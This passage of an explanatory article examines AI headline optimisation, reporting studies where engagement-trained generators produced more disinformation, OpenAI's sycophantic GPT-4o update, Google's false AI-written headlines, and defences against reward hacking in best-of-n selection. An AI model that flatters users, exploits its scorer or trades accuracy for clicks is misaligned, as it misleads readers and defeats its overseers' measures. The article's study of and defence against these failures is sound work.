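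Serra-Garcia (2026) varied the incentives of freelance professional writers and studied what their readers learned. An earlier version of the paper reports that incentives to grab attention could leave readers with less knowledge and more biased beliefs. Serra-Garcia identifies missing information as one cause, so a text can mislead without stating anything false. Missing information can harm readers most when they see only the headline.

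A misleading headline can also affect people who read the article. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* cites a 2014 experiment by Ecker and colleagues in which some headlines emphasised a secondary point rather than the main one. Participants who saw those headlines remembered fewer of the article's key facts.

### The cost of showing less clickbait

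The Czech web company Seznam.cz has tested how many clicks a platform loses by demoting clickbait. Its feed recommends articles, videos and podcasts to millions of people a day, and an internal model rates how closely each title resembles clickbait, from 0 to 1. In *Clickbait Mitigation in Industrial Recommender System*, Blahut, Koupil and colleagues ran live A/B tests to compare four ways of using that rating.

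The simplest method multiplies an item's ranking score by a factor that falls as the clickbait rating rises. An item rated 0.1 keeps 98% of its score, one rated 0.3 keeps 70%, and one rated 0.5 keeps 42%. The second method gives the clickbait rating a separate path through the recommendation model, so the model can learn how much of an item's appeal comes from clickbait. It then sets the rating to zero when ranking items. The third adds a clickbait penalty to the model's training. The fourth uses reinforcement learning, with a limit on how far the model can move from its original behaviour.

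| Method | Heavy clickbait shown | Clicks | Time spent | Immediate exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ranking score | −77.9% | −2.9% | −1.5% | −3.3% |
| Separate path | −12.1% | −0.6% | +0.8% | −0.3% |
| Training penalty | −81.4% | −14.7% | +2.2% | −13.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | −43.5% | −14.6% | −3.2% | −6.1% |

Seznam could therefore remove more than three-quarters of its heavy clickbait while losing about 3% of its clicks. The training penalty removed only slightly more and lost five times as many clicks. Part of that loss probably came from changing the recommendation model rather than from removing clickbait, since reinforcement learning lost just as many clicks while removing much less heavy clickbait. The training penalty also reduced milder clickbait more than the simplest method did.

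With the training penalty, people clicked 14.7% less but spent 2.2% more total time on the articles they opened, or about 20% more time per click. They were also less likely to leave an article immediately. If time spent reflects satisfaction, some of the lost clicks were worth little to readers.

But time spent, like clicks, is only a proxy for what readers want, and Blahut and colleagues did not survey readers about satisfaction. They also report no confidence intervals, which matters most for changes of less than one per cent. The platform demoted whole articles, whereas a headline optimiser chooses wording for one article. A publisher who replaced a teaser with an accurate headline would keep the article in the feed, so the loss of clicks could differ.

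### Training on an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how accuracy changes when a generator learns from its audience. One of their three tasks was to write social media posts about news articles, which resembles writing headlines. The generators were two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

El and Zou had a generator write two posts for each of 1,024 articles. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 readers with different biographies, who each chose a post and explained why. El and Zou fine-tuned the generator on the winning posts. In a second version of the training, the generator also learned to predict the readers' explanations. The researchers then compared the trained and original generators on another 1,024 articles, using GPT-4o to check each post against its article.

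| Generator and training | Share of contests won against the original | Posts with disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | — | 1.66% |
| Qwen, winning posts | 55.4% | 3.97% |
| Qwen, winning posts and explanations | 57.5% | 4.79% |
| Llama, original | — | 7.78% |
| Llama, winning posts | 52.8% | 6.64% |
| Llama, winning posts and explanations | 52.4% | 5.53% |

The abstract describes the best Qwen result as a 7.5% engagement boost with 188.6% more disinformation. The boost is a win rate 7.5 percentage points above an even contest, not 7.5% more clicks. Disinformation rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's posts also became more popular but contained less disinformation than before.

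An article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, gave a death toll of at least 78, but the trained Qwen generator wrote 80 in its post. The simulated readers saw only the posts, so they could not notice the error. They may have preferred posts with specific figures, whether or not the figures were right. El and Zou point out that real readers could use outside knowledge to reject false claims. Real readers can also compare the post with the article, but only after they have clicked.

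The other tasks were sales pitches and election messages. The generators had instructions to stay truthful, but misrepresentation and disinformation still rose on both tasks. El and Zou interpret this as a side effect of competitive success. That explanation poorly fits the result for Qwen trained on winning sales pitches, whose misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% even though it won only 50.1% of contests against the original. Fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the change, and a control trained on randomly chosen pitches would have helped to separate that effect from the effect of selecting winners.

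The findings also depended on the audience. With simulated readers based on demographic profiles instead of biographies, the second kind of training raised Qwen's disinformation on social media by 77%, but the first kind lowered it by 12%. Llama's disinformation fell with both kinds of training. In elections, disinformation hardly changed on average, although populist language increased with both audiences. GPT-4o's checks also add uncertainty. They matched human judgments on 18 of 20 social media posts, which is encouraging, but 20 posts are too few to test for errors this rare.

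El and Zou tested one generator, the trained Llama, on people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred its sales pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. This is good evidence that the simulation predicted preferences for sales pitches. The participants didn't judge the social media posts, so the Qwen result is still based on simulated readers.

A similar problem arose in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it within four days. In an early assessment, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert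 testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. A perfect predictor of that test would also have given the update a good score. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

### AI-written headlines in Google's feeds

In late 2025 Google began replacing some publishers' headlines with AI-written ones in Discover, the personalised feed on many Android phones and in Google's app. Several were false. Ars Technica, a technology site, had warned readers not to expect Valve's Steam Machine to be priced like a games console. The Decoder reported that Google's version was "Steam Machine price revealed", although the article didn't reveal a price.

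Other publishers had similar complaints. An article advising readers that a faster wireless charger wouldn't make much difference became "Qi2 slows older Pixels". Its publisher calls that headline false in 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’*. According to Android Authority, a story about *Baldur's Gate 3* players building an army of unkillable children became "BG3 players exploit children". PC Gamer, which had published the story, noted that under Google's own rules, sites shouldn't announce a release date in a headline when the article doesn't contain one.

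Google first described the feature as a small test. By January 2026 the company had made it permanent, saying that it "performs well for user satisfaction". Google also said that the AI-written headline described a topic covered by several sites rather than rewriting one article's headline. But CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) reports that these headlines often link to just one story. One of them, "US reverses foreign drone ban", appeared above a PCMag article that reported the opposite.

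Google later also tried rewriting headlines in its search results. In March 2026, The Verge found that the headline "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible" had become "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Google told CJR that this was a small experiment in matching titles to searches and that it had no plans to roll it out. But it has remained interested in AI-written material for Discover. Southern (2026), in *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover*, describes October job listings for teams that would generate and recommend it.

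These reports show that AI-written headlines can mislead, but none shows that Google selected or trained the headlines to get clicks. Google did say that it was testing the interface to help people click through, but that concerns the layout around the headlines. Ordinary summarisation errors could explain the false headlines, especially when a model has to compress an article into about four words.

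Google's claim about satisfaction could still be true. Readers learn that the headline "Steam Machine price revealed" is wrong only if they open the article, so those who scroll past have no reason to be dissatisfied. Google hasn't explained how it measured satisfaction, so we don't know whether its measure would reflect errors that readers never discovered.

### The case for clicks

Clicks have the advantage of being plentiful, and a site collects them without asking readers for anything extra. They also record what people do. Someone answering a survey can say they would read a serious article without having to read it, whereas clicking takes at least a little time.

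Engaging headlines don't have to mislead. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* distinguishes deceptive clickbait, which misrepresents the story, from clickbait that makes readers curious about something in the story. Blahut and colleagues found that some of Seznam's clickbait titles led to articles that kept readers interested. There is also little evidence that clickbait divides society. SSRMC, at the College of William & Mary, cites a 2019 study by Munger that found no relationship between clickbait consumption and polarisation.

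When several accurate headlines compete for the same article, extra clicks usually mean that more people read something worthwhile. If a headline gets 30% more clicks, the share of satisfied readers has to fall by more than 23% for fewer people to be satisfied overall. The teaser in the opening example reduces that share by 25%, so it satisfies slightly fewer people. A publisher who cares more about disappointed readers would reject a headline over a smaller drop, while one who mainly needs advertising revenue might accept the teaser anyway.

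Clicks are also hard to replace. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that AdLlama's click-through rate is a proxy for results such as purchases, which are rarer. Time spent is easier to collect, but a reader may stay on a page because the article is good or because the answer is hard to find. Asking people directly doesn't fully solve the problem, since GPT-4o's users gave their thumbs-up voluntarily and the signal still favoured flattery.

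## Methods that limit the damage

A publisher that keeps using clicks as its measure can guard against some of the ways a search fails. Most remedies address the gap between the predictor's score and actual clicks. They shorten the search or make it less aggressive, lower the scores of headlines the predictor probably misjudges, or replace predictions with live results. Addressing the gap between clicks and the publisher's true goal requires checking something other than clicks, such as whether the article supports the headline.

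### Limiting the search

HedgeTune, a procedure by Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the number of candidates at which the true result peaks. It needs a sample of candidates with both a predictor score and a true result, and works as follows:

1. Convert each score to a rank between 0 and 1.
2. Estimate from the true results how the average result of best-of-*n* changes when *n* rises slightly.
3. Find the *n* at which that change is zero, and round it to a whole number.

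The procedure assumes that results change direction only once, which can be wrong when there are several kinds of exploit. Obtaining the true results takes the most effort. A laboratory can get them from a larger and slower reward model, but a publisher needs A/B tests, including tests of low-scoring headlines. Khalaf and colleagues describe the calibration as a one-time job, but a publisher should repeat it after changing the generator or the prompt.

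Another option is to keep all the candidates but pick less greedily. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces the automatic win for the top scorer with a lottery in which higher scores get better odds. If candidate *i* has score *s*ᵢ, its chance of winning is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j/\lambda}}$$

With λ close to zero this is ordinary best-of-*n*, and with a very large λ it is a random pick. (Khalaf and colleagues define λ the other way up.) The table applies the formula to the six scores from the invented batch in which headline B won by luck:

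| Headline | Score | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2.7 | 96.1% | 72.5% | 44.1% |
| D | 0.8 | 2.2% | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| E | 0.4 | 1.0% | 7.3% | 14.0% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5% | 5.4% | 12.0% |
| A | −0.3 | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.8% |
| F | −2.7 | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.0% |

Softening gives D, the most appealing headline, a chance of being picked, but it also gives one to E, the worst. With λ at 1, the average appeal of the pick is 0.27, slightly below B's 0.30. In the normal-error model, softening always lowers the average appeal of the pick, because a higher score always means a higher expected appeal. Softening can help only when the highest scores are misleading.

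Even then, the formula's input matters. If B contained the exploit phrase and scored 10, it would win over 99.9% of the time at λ = 1. HedgeTune avoids this by applying the formula to ranks, which can't exceed 1. With ranks, if the generator's scores have a standard deviation of 2 and λ is 0.2, B wins 58% of the time with a score of 2.7 and 68% of the time with a score of 10.

Softening by rank also limits the effect of a long search. At λ = 0.2, the top-ranked headlines become about five times as common as in the generator's own output, however many candidates there are. In the earlier example, where one headline in 200 contained the phrase, the average appeal with softening levels off at about 0.50, whereas plain best-of-*n* gives 0.59 with six candidates and −0.98 with 1,000. A publisher with six candidates would therefore lose a little appeal in exchange for protection it hardly needs.

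The measured benefits also come from searches over many candidates. Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relationship between score and quality for the top 5%. In this test, a calibrated soft choice beat plain best-of-*n* by 10%, starting at about 50 candidates. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried softening in robot control with 75 candidates. No single setting was best for both safety and task completion, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

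Regularised best-of-*n* subtracts a penalty from each candidate's score for moving away from the generator's usual output. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes two versions that measure this distance differently. It also cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the training labels were wrong and best-of-*n* got worse beyond 16 candidates. Sriraman and Block have since designed a simpler version whose guarantee doesn't weaken as *n* grows.

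A publisher can get a similar effect without any mathematics by drawing 60 candidates and choosing at random among the ten highest scorers. No headline can then appear more than six times as often as the generator produces it, which is also the limit for best-of-6. If one headline in 200 contains the phrase, this method gives an average appeal of about 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the best of 60. Best-of-*n* with the ideal *n* of about 22 would give 0.75, but finding that *n* requires calibration.

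### Distrusting unfamiliar text

Limits on the search apply equally to all high-scoring candidates. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that such limits also rule out good answers that are slightly unusual. Their method, Caution, estimates how unfamiliar each candidate is and lowers its score accordingly.

A reward model turns a text into a long list of numbers before it produces a score. Yu and colleagues train a small second network to predict those numbers for typical texts. The small network predicts them well for text like its training examples and badly for other text, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The adjusted score is

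$$\text{score} - \lambda \times (\text{prediction error})^2$$

and the highest adjusted score wins. Training needs prompts and sample answers but no human labels, and checking a candidate costs about as much as scoring it.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on answers by a small Llama model to questions with known solutions. The table gives the share of correct picks with 512 candidates, with the best share at any *n* in brackets:

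| Test | Score alone | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 71.5% (79.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) | 80.3% (81.3%) |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7% (17.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on school maths, the source of its training examples. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and taking the most typical answer worked best. This result may not carry over to headlines, because a typical answer to a maths problem follows the required format and is often right, while a typical headline may be dull.

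It also matters which text is treated as "typical". Yu and colleagues used the generator's own answers as a stand-in for the reward model's training data. If a publisher did this and the generator used the exploit phrase in every tenth headline, the phrase would look familiar and get little penalty. Archive headlines would be better, since the predictor was trained on them. The small network should also stay small. Larger versions reproduced the reward model's numbers more accurately but picked fewer correct answers, apparently because they predicted those numbers well for unfamiliar text too.

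### Several predictors

An ensemble scores each candidate headline with several predictors and combines the results. Averaging the scores cancels some of the predictors' separate errors. Using the lowest score is more cautious, because a headline then does well only if every predictor scores it highly.

Taking the lowest score from several predictors can mislead, because Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between a predictor's scores. One predictor may add 100 to the score of every headline for an article while another adds nothing, and the lowest score would then always come from the second. Subtracting each predictor's average for the batch removes this offset. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, corrected for the offset during training instead.

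They tested ensembles of five reward models on tasks that included summarising Reddit posts. In some ensembles the models differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training, and in others they had separate pretraining, the long first stage on general text. A larger reward model then compared the selected summaries with the generator's ordinary ones:

| Scorer | Selected summary preferred |
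|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five models with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

Separate pretraining helped because it made the models' mistakes less alike. It is also expensive, since it means training each model from scratch. A publisher could get some of the same variety by fine-tuning base models from different developers.

An ensemble cannot correct an error that all its members share, however their scores are combined. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot generator against an ensemble, about half of its answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. In summarisation, the summaries doubled in length. Generators trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave them less to get wrong. Every member gave these outputs high scores, so neither the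 average nor the lowest score could reveal the problem.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared error costs. If *J* predictors have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as good as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent predictors. In their tests four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a ρ of about 0.56. Applied to a predictor as accurate as Nextdoor's, this raises the expected gain from six candidates from 0.64 to 0.74 standard deviations. Four independent predictors would raise it to 0.96, while any number of predictors with that correlation would stop at 0.78.

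Afrin and Shihab prove that agreement among the predictors can't be a sign of safety, because adding the same error to every predictor's score leaves their disagreement unchanged. Only evidence from outside the ensemble can reveal such an error. They also compared ways of combining five judges that chose among 32 answers to maths problems. The ensemble picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average, and no method clearly beat simply averaging the judges' scores. Only 3% of the generator's answers were correct, so the test had little power to separate the methods.

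Training exploits evaluators' shared errors more than selection does. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a generator trained against several evaluators improved more smoothly than one trained against a single evaluator, but its true accuracy still eventually fell while the reward kept rising. A likely reason, given in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), is that ensemble members often come from the same base model. Headline predictors trained on Upworthy's archive would also share the archive's gaps.

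### Checking with something else

A held-out evaluator is a second predictor that is not used to choose the headlines, like the reward model that Meta used to select a version of AdLlama from before its decline. A publisher could train one on half of its A/B tests and use it to score the chosen headlines. If the first predictor's scores keep rising with *n* and the second's don't, the publisher should not increase *n* further. Splitting the data leaves less to train each predictor, although in Jung and An's tests the second half of the data added only about two points of accuracy. This check addresses only the gap between score and clicks.

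A faithfulness test addresses the true goal directly by checking whether the article supports the headline. A person or a language model can do the checking, though automatic versions make their own mistakes. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) reports signs that such scores respond to superficial cues, and describes how someone could collect phrases common in high-scoring summaries and paste them into others to raise their scores.

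These mistakes matter more when the test helps to choose the headline. The winner then has to pass the test and score highly with the predictor, so the search tends to select headlines that pass by mistake and attract clicks. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyse this combination of a filter and a search in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. If a share *q* of the generator's output is bad, passes the filter and outscores everything acceptable, the chance that best-of-*n* picks a bad text is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, the same formula as for the exploit phrase.

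Suppose that 20% of a generator's headlines mislead readers, that misleading headlines always outscore accurate ones, and that the filter catches 90% of the misleading ones without rejecting any accurate ones. Then 2% of all candidates are misleading headlines that pass the filter. With six candidates, the highest-scoring headline that passes is misleading 11% of the time, compared with 74% without the filter. With 100 candidates, it is misleading 87% of the time even with the filter. The filter is worth having in a small search, but its 90% success rate does not show how often the selected headline will mislead.

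Asking for rewrites until one passes has the same effect as a longer search. So does putting the test into the generator's training or writing process. Corbitt's second judge was part of the reward, and Aperstein and colleagues steered each word with a clickbait score. After that, a low clickbait score is no longer independent evidence that a headline is restrained. The measurement has to come from a check that the system has not already optimised, which may mean a person reading a random sample of the published headlines. (Meta's 65% ceiling on its chatbot's win rate and the Yale project's tested explanations work differently, by limiting or guiding the training.)

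A publisher can also restrict what a weak judge may decide. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a judge chose among four answers to each of 30 questions. With full authority, it picked three correct answers, compared with four from always taking the first answer and six from a majority vote. When the judge could overrule the default only with separately certified evidence, the system picked eight. These numbers are very small, but the arrangement is easy to copy, and an editor's own headline can serve as the default.

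### Testing on real readers

Testing headlines on live readers corrects the predictor's errors about clicks, but some readers see weaker headlines during the test. A standard A/B test divides readers equally among the headlines throughout. A bandit algorithm shifts readers towards the better headlines as results arrive, but it starts with no information about which are better. LOLA, by Ye and colleagues, starts from a language model's predictions instead.

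LOLA treats each predicted click rate as if it came from readers who had already seen the headline. Ye and colleagues found that 1,000 imaginary readers worked well on their tuning data, so a prediction of 1.5% counts as 15 clicks from 1,000 showings. For each new reader, the algorithm calculates two optimistic estimates for every headline:

$$U_1 = \frac{c}{v} + a\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{v}} \qquad\qquad U_2 = \frac{c + \mu m}{v + m} + a\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{v+m}}$$

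Here *c* is the headline's real clicks, *v* its real showings, *t* the total showings of all the headlines, μ the predicted click rate and *m* the number of imaginary readers. The square-root terms allow for uncertainty and are larger for headlines that few readers have seen; *a* sets their size (0.08 in the tests). LOLA takes the lower of the two estimates for each headline, shows the reader the headline with the highest resulting figure, records whether the reader clicks, and repeats.

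Suppose that the model predicted 1.5% for headline A and 1.0% for headline B, and that each has now had 1,000 showings:

| Headline | Real clicks | *U*₁ | *U*₂ | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1.50% | 1.64% | 1.50% |
| B | 13 | 2.00% | 1.64% | 1.64% |

The next reader sees B. The imaginary clicks exactly cancel B's real lead in *U*₂, but *U*₁ is calculated without the prediction and reflects A's worse-than-expected results. LOLA uses both because, with *U*₂ alone, a badly overrated headline could keep its advantage for a long time.

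Ye and colleagues simulated the method on held-out Upworthy tests, treating each headline's archived click rate as its true rate. The A/B test they compared it with showed the headlines equally often for the first 20% of showings, then showed only the leader.

| Total showings per headline | Gain over A/B test | Gain over bandit without predictions | Gain over predictions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
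| 50 | 8.69% | 6.95% | 0.09% (could be chance) |
| 200 | 8.16% | 4.98% | 1.78% |
| 1,000 | 5.08% | 2.23% | 5.02% |

With very little traffic, nearly all of the gain comes from the predictions. The live results become useful as readers accumulate. With 50 showings per headline, the 8.69% gain is only about one extra click for every five articles. The simulation also assumes that a headline's click rate never changes, which would not be true of real news traffic, and all the headlines came from Upworthy's staff.

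Later systems also combine predictions with live tests. Chen and colleagues use a bandit for new headlines and, once there is enough data, switch to a trained ranker that also uses information about the reader. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) found modest overall gains from starting with a language model's predictions, mostly where feedback was scarce. Relying heavily on those predictions also reduced the variety of comments readers saw. Too much trust in the starting predictions can therefore prevent the live test from collecting the evidence that would correct them.

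These methods don't help if clicks are the wrong goal. LOLA would learn that the disappointing teaser from the earlier example gets more clicks than the accurate headline, and would show it to most readers. Ye and colleagues point out that the algorithm can optimise for time spent instead of clicks, but then it will find whatever raises that. An editor therefore has to remove unacceptable headlines before the test begins.

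### A procedure for six candidates

Suppose an editor has an article about a city that made its buses free. Passenger numbers rose by 12%, but car traffic didn't fall. The editor wrote one plain headline, D, and a generator wrote five more. Two predictors score all six, and the table shows each score minus that predictor's average for the batch.

| | Headline | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Average |
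|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Free buses ended this city's traffic jams | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| B | Free buses filled up. The roads didn't empty | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| C | This city made buses free. You won't believe what drivers did | 1.9 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| D | Free bus trial: 12% more passengers, same traffic | −1.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| E | Why free buses didn't get drivers out of their cars | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
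| F | Council publishes results of bus trial | −4.0 | −2.4 | −3.2 |

1. **Read the headlines before looking at the scores.** The editor rejects A, which contradicts the article, and C, which promises a surprise that the article doesn't contain. Both predictors put A first, so no way of combining them would have caught it. If fewer than two headlines survive, the editor writes another instead of generating new batches until something scores well.

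2. **Compare the rest.** B has the highest average and also the highest minimum. An editor with no trained predictor can ask a language model to compare the headlines two at a time, in both orders. Landesberg found that direct comparison of two answers achieved 61.2% of the possible gain, compared with 21.1% for separate ratings.

3. **Shrink the lead.** B beats D by 1.4. If both predictors are as accurate as Nextdoor's and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, about 31% of that lead is real, or 0.43 standard deviations. With a spread of 0.2 percentage points in click rates, B should gain about 0.09 points over D. That is enough to prefer B if the editor likes both equally, but not enough to outweigh a real objection to it.

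4. **Test B against D if there are readers to spare.** With 3,600 showings each, chance alone moves the difference by about 0.23 points, so one article can't confirm a gain of 0.09. The editor should pool the results of many articles, and record a second measure such as immediate exits as well as clicks.

5. **Keep checking the predictors.** On a random sample of articles, the editor tests every acceptable headline, including the low scorers, and uses the results to estimate how well the best of two, three or more would have done. If three candidates do as well as six, the editor asks for three. If the top scorer does no better than a random pick, the editor stops using the scores.
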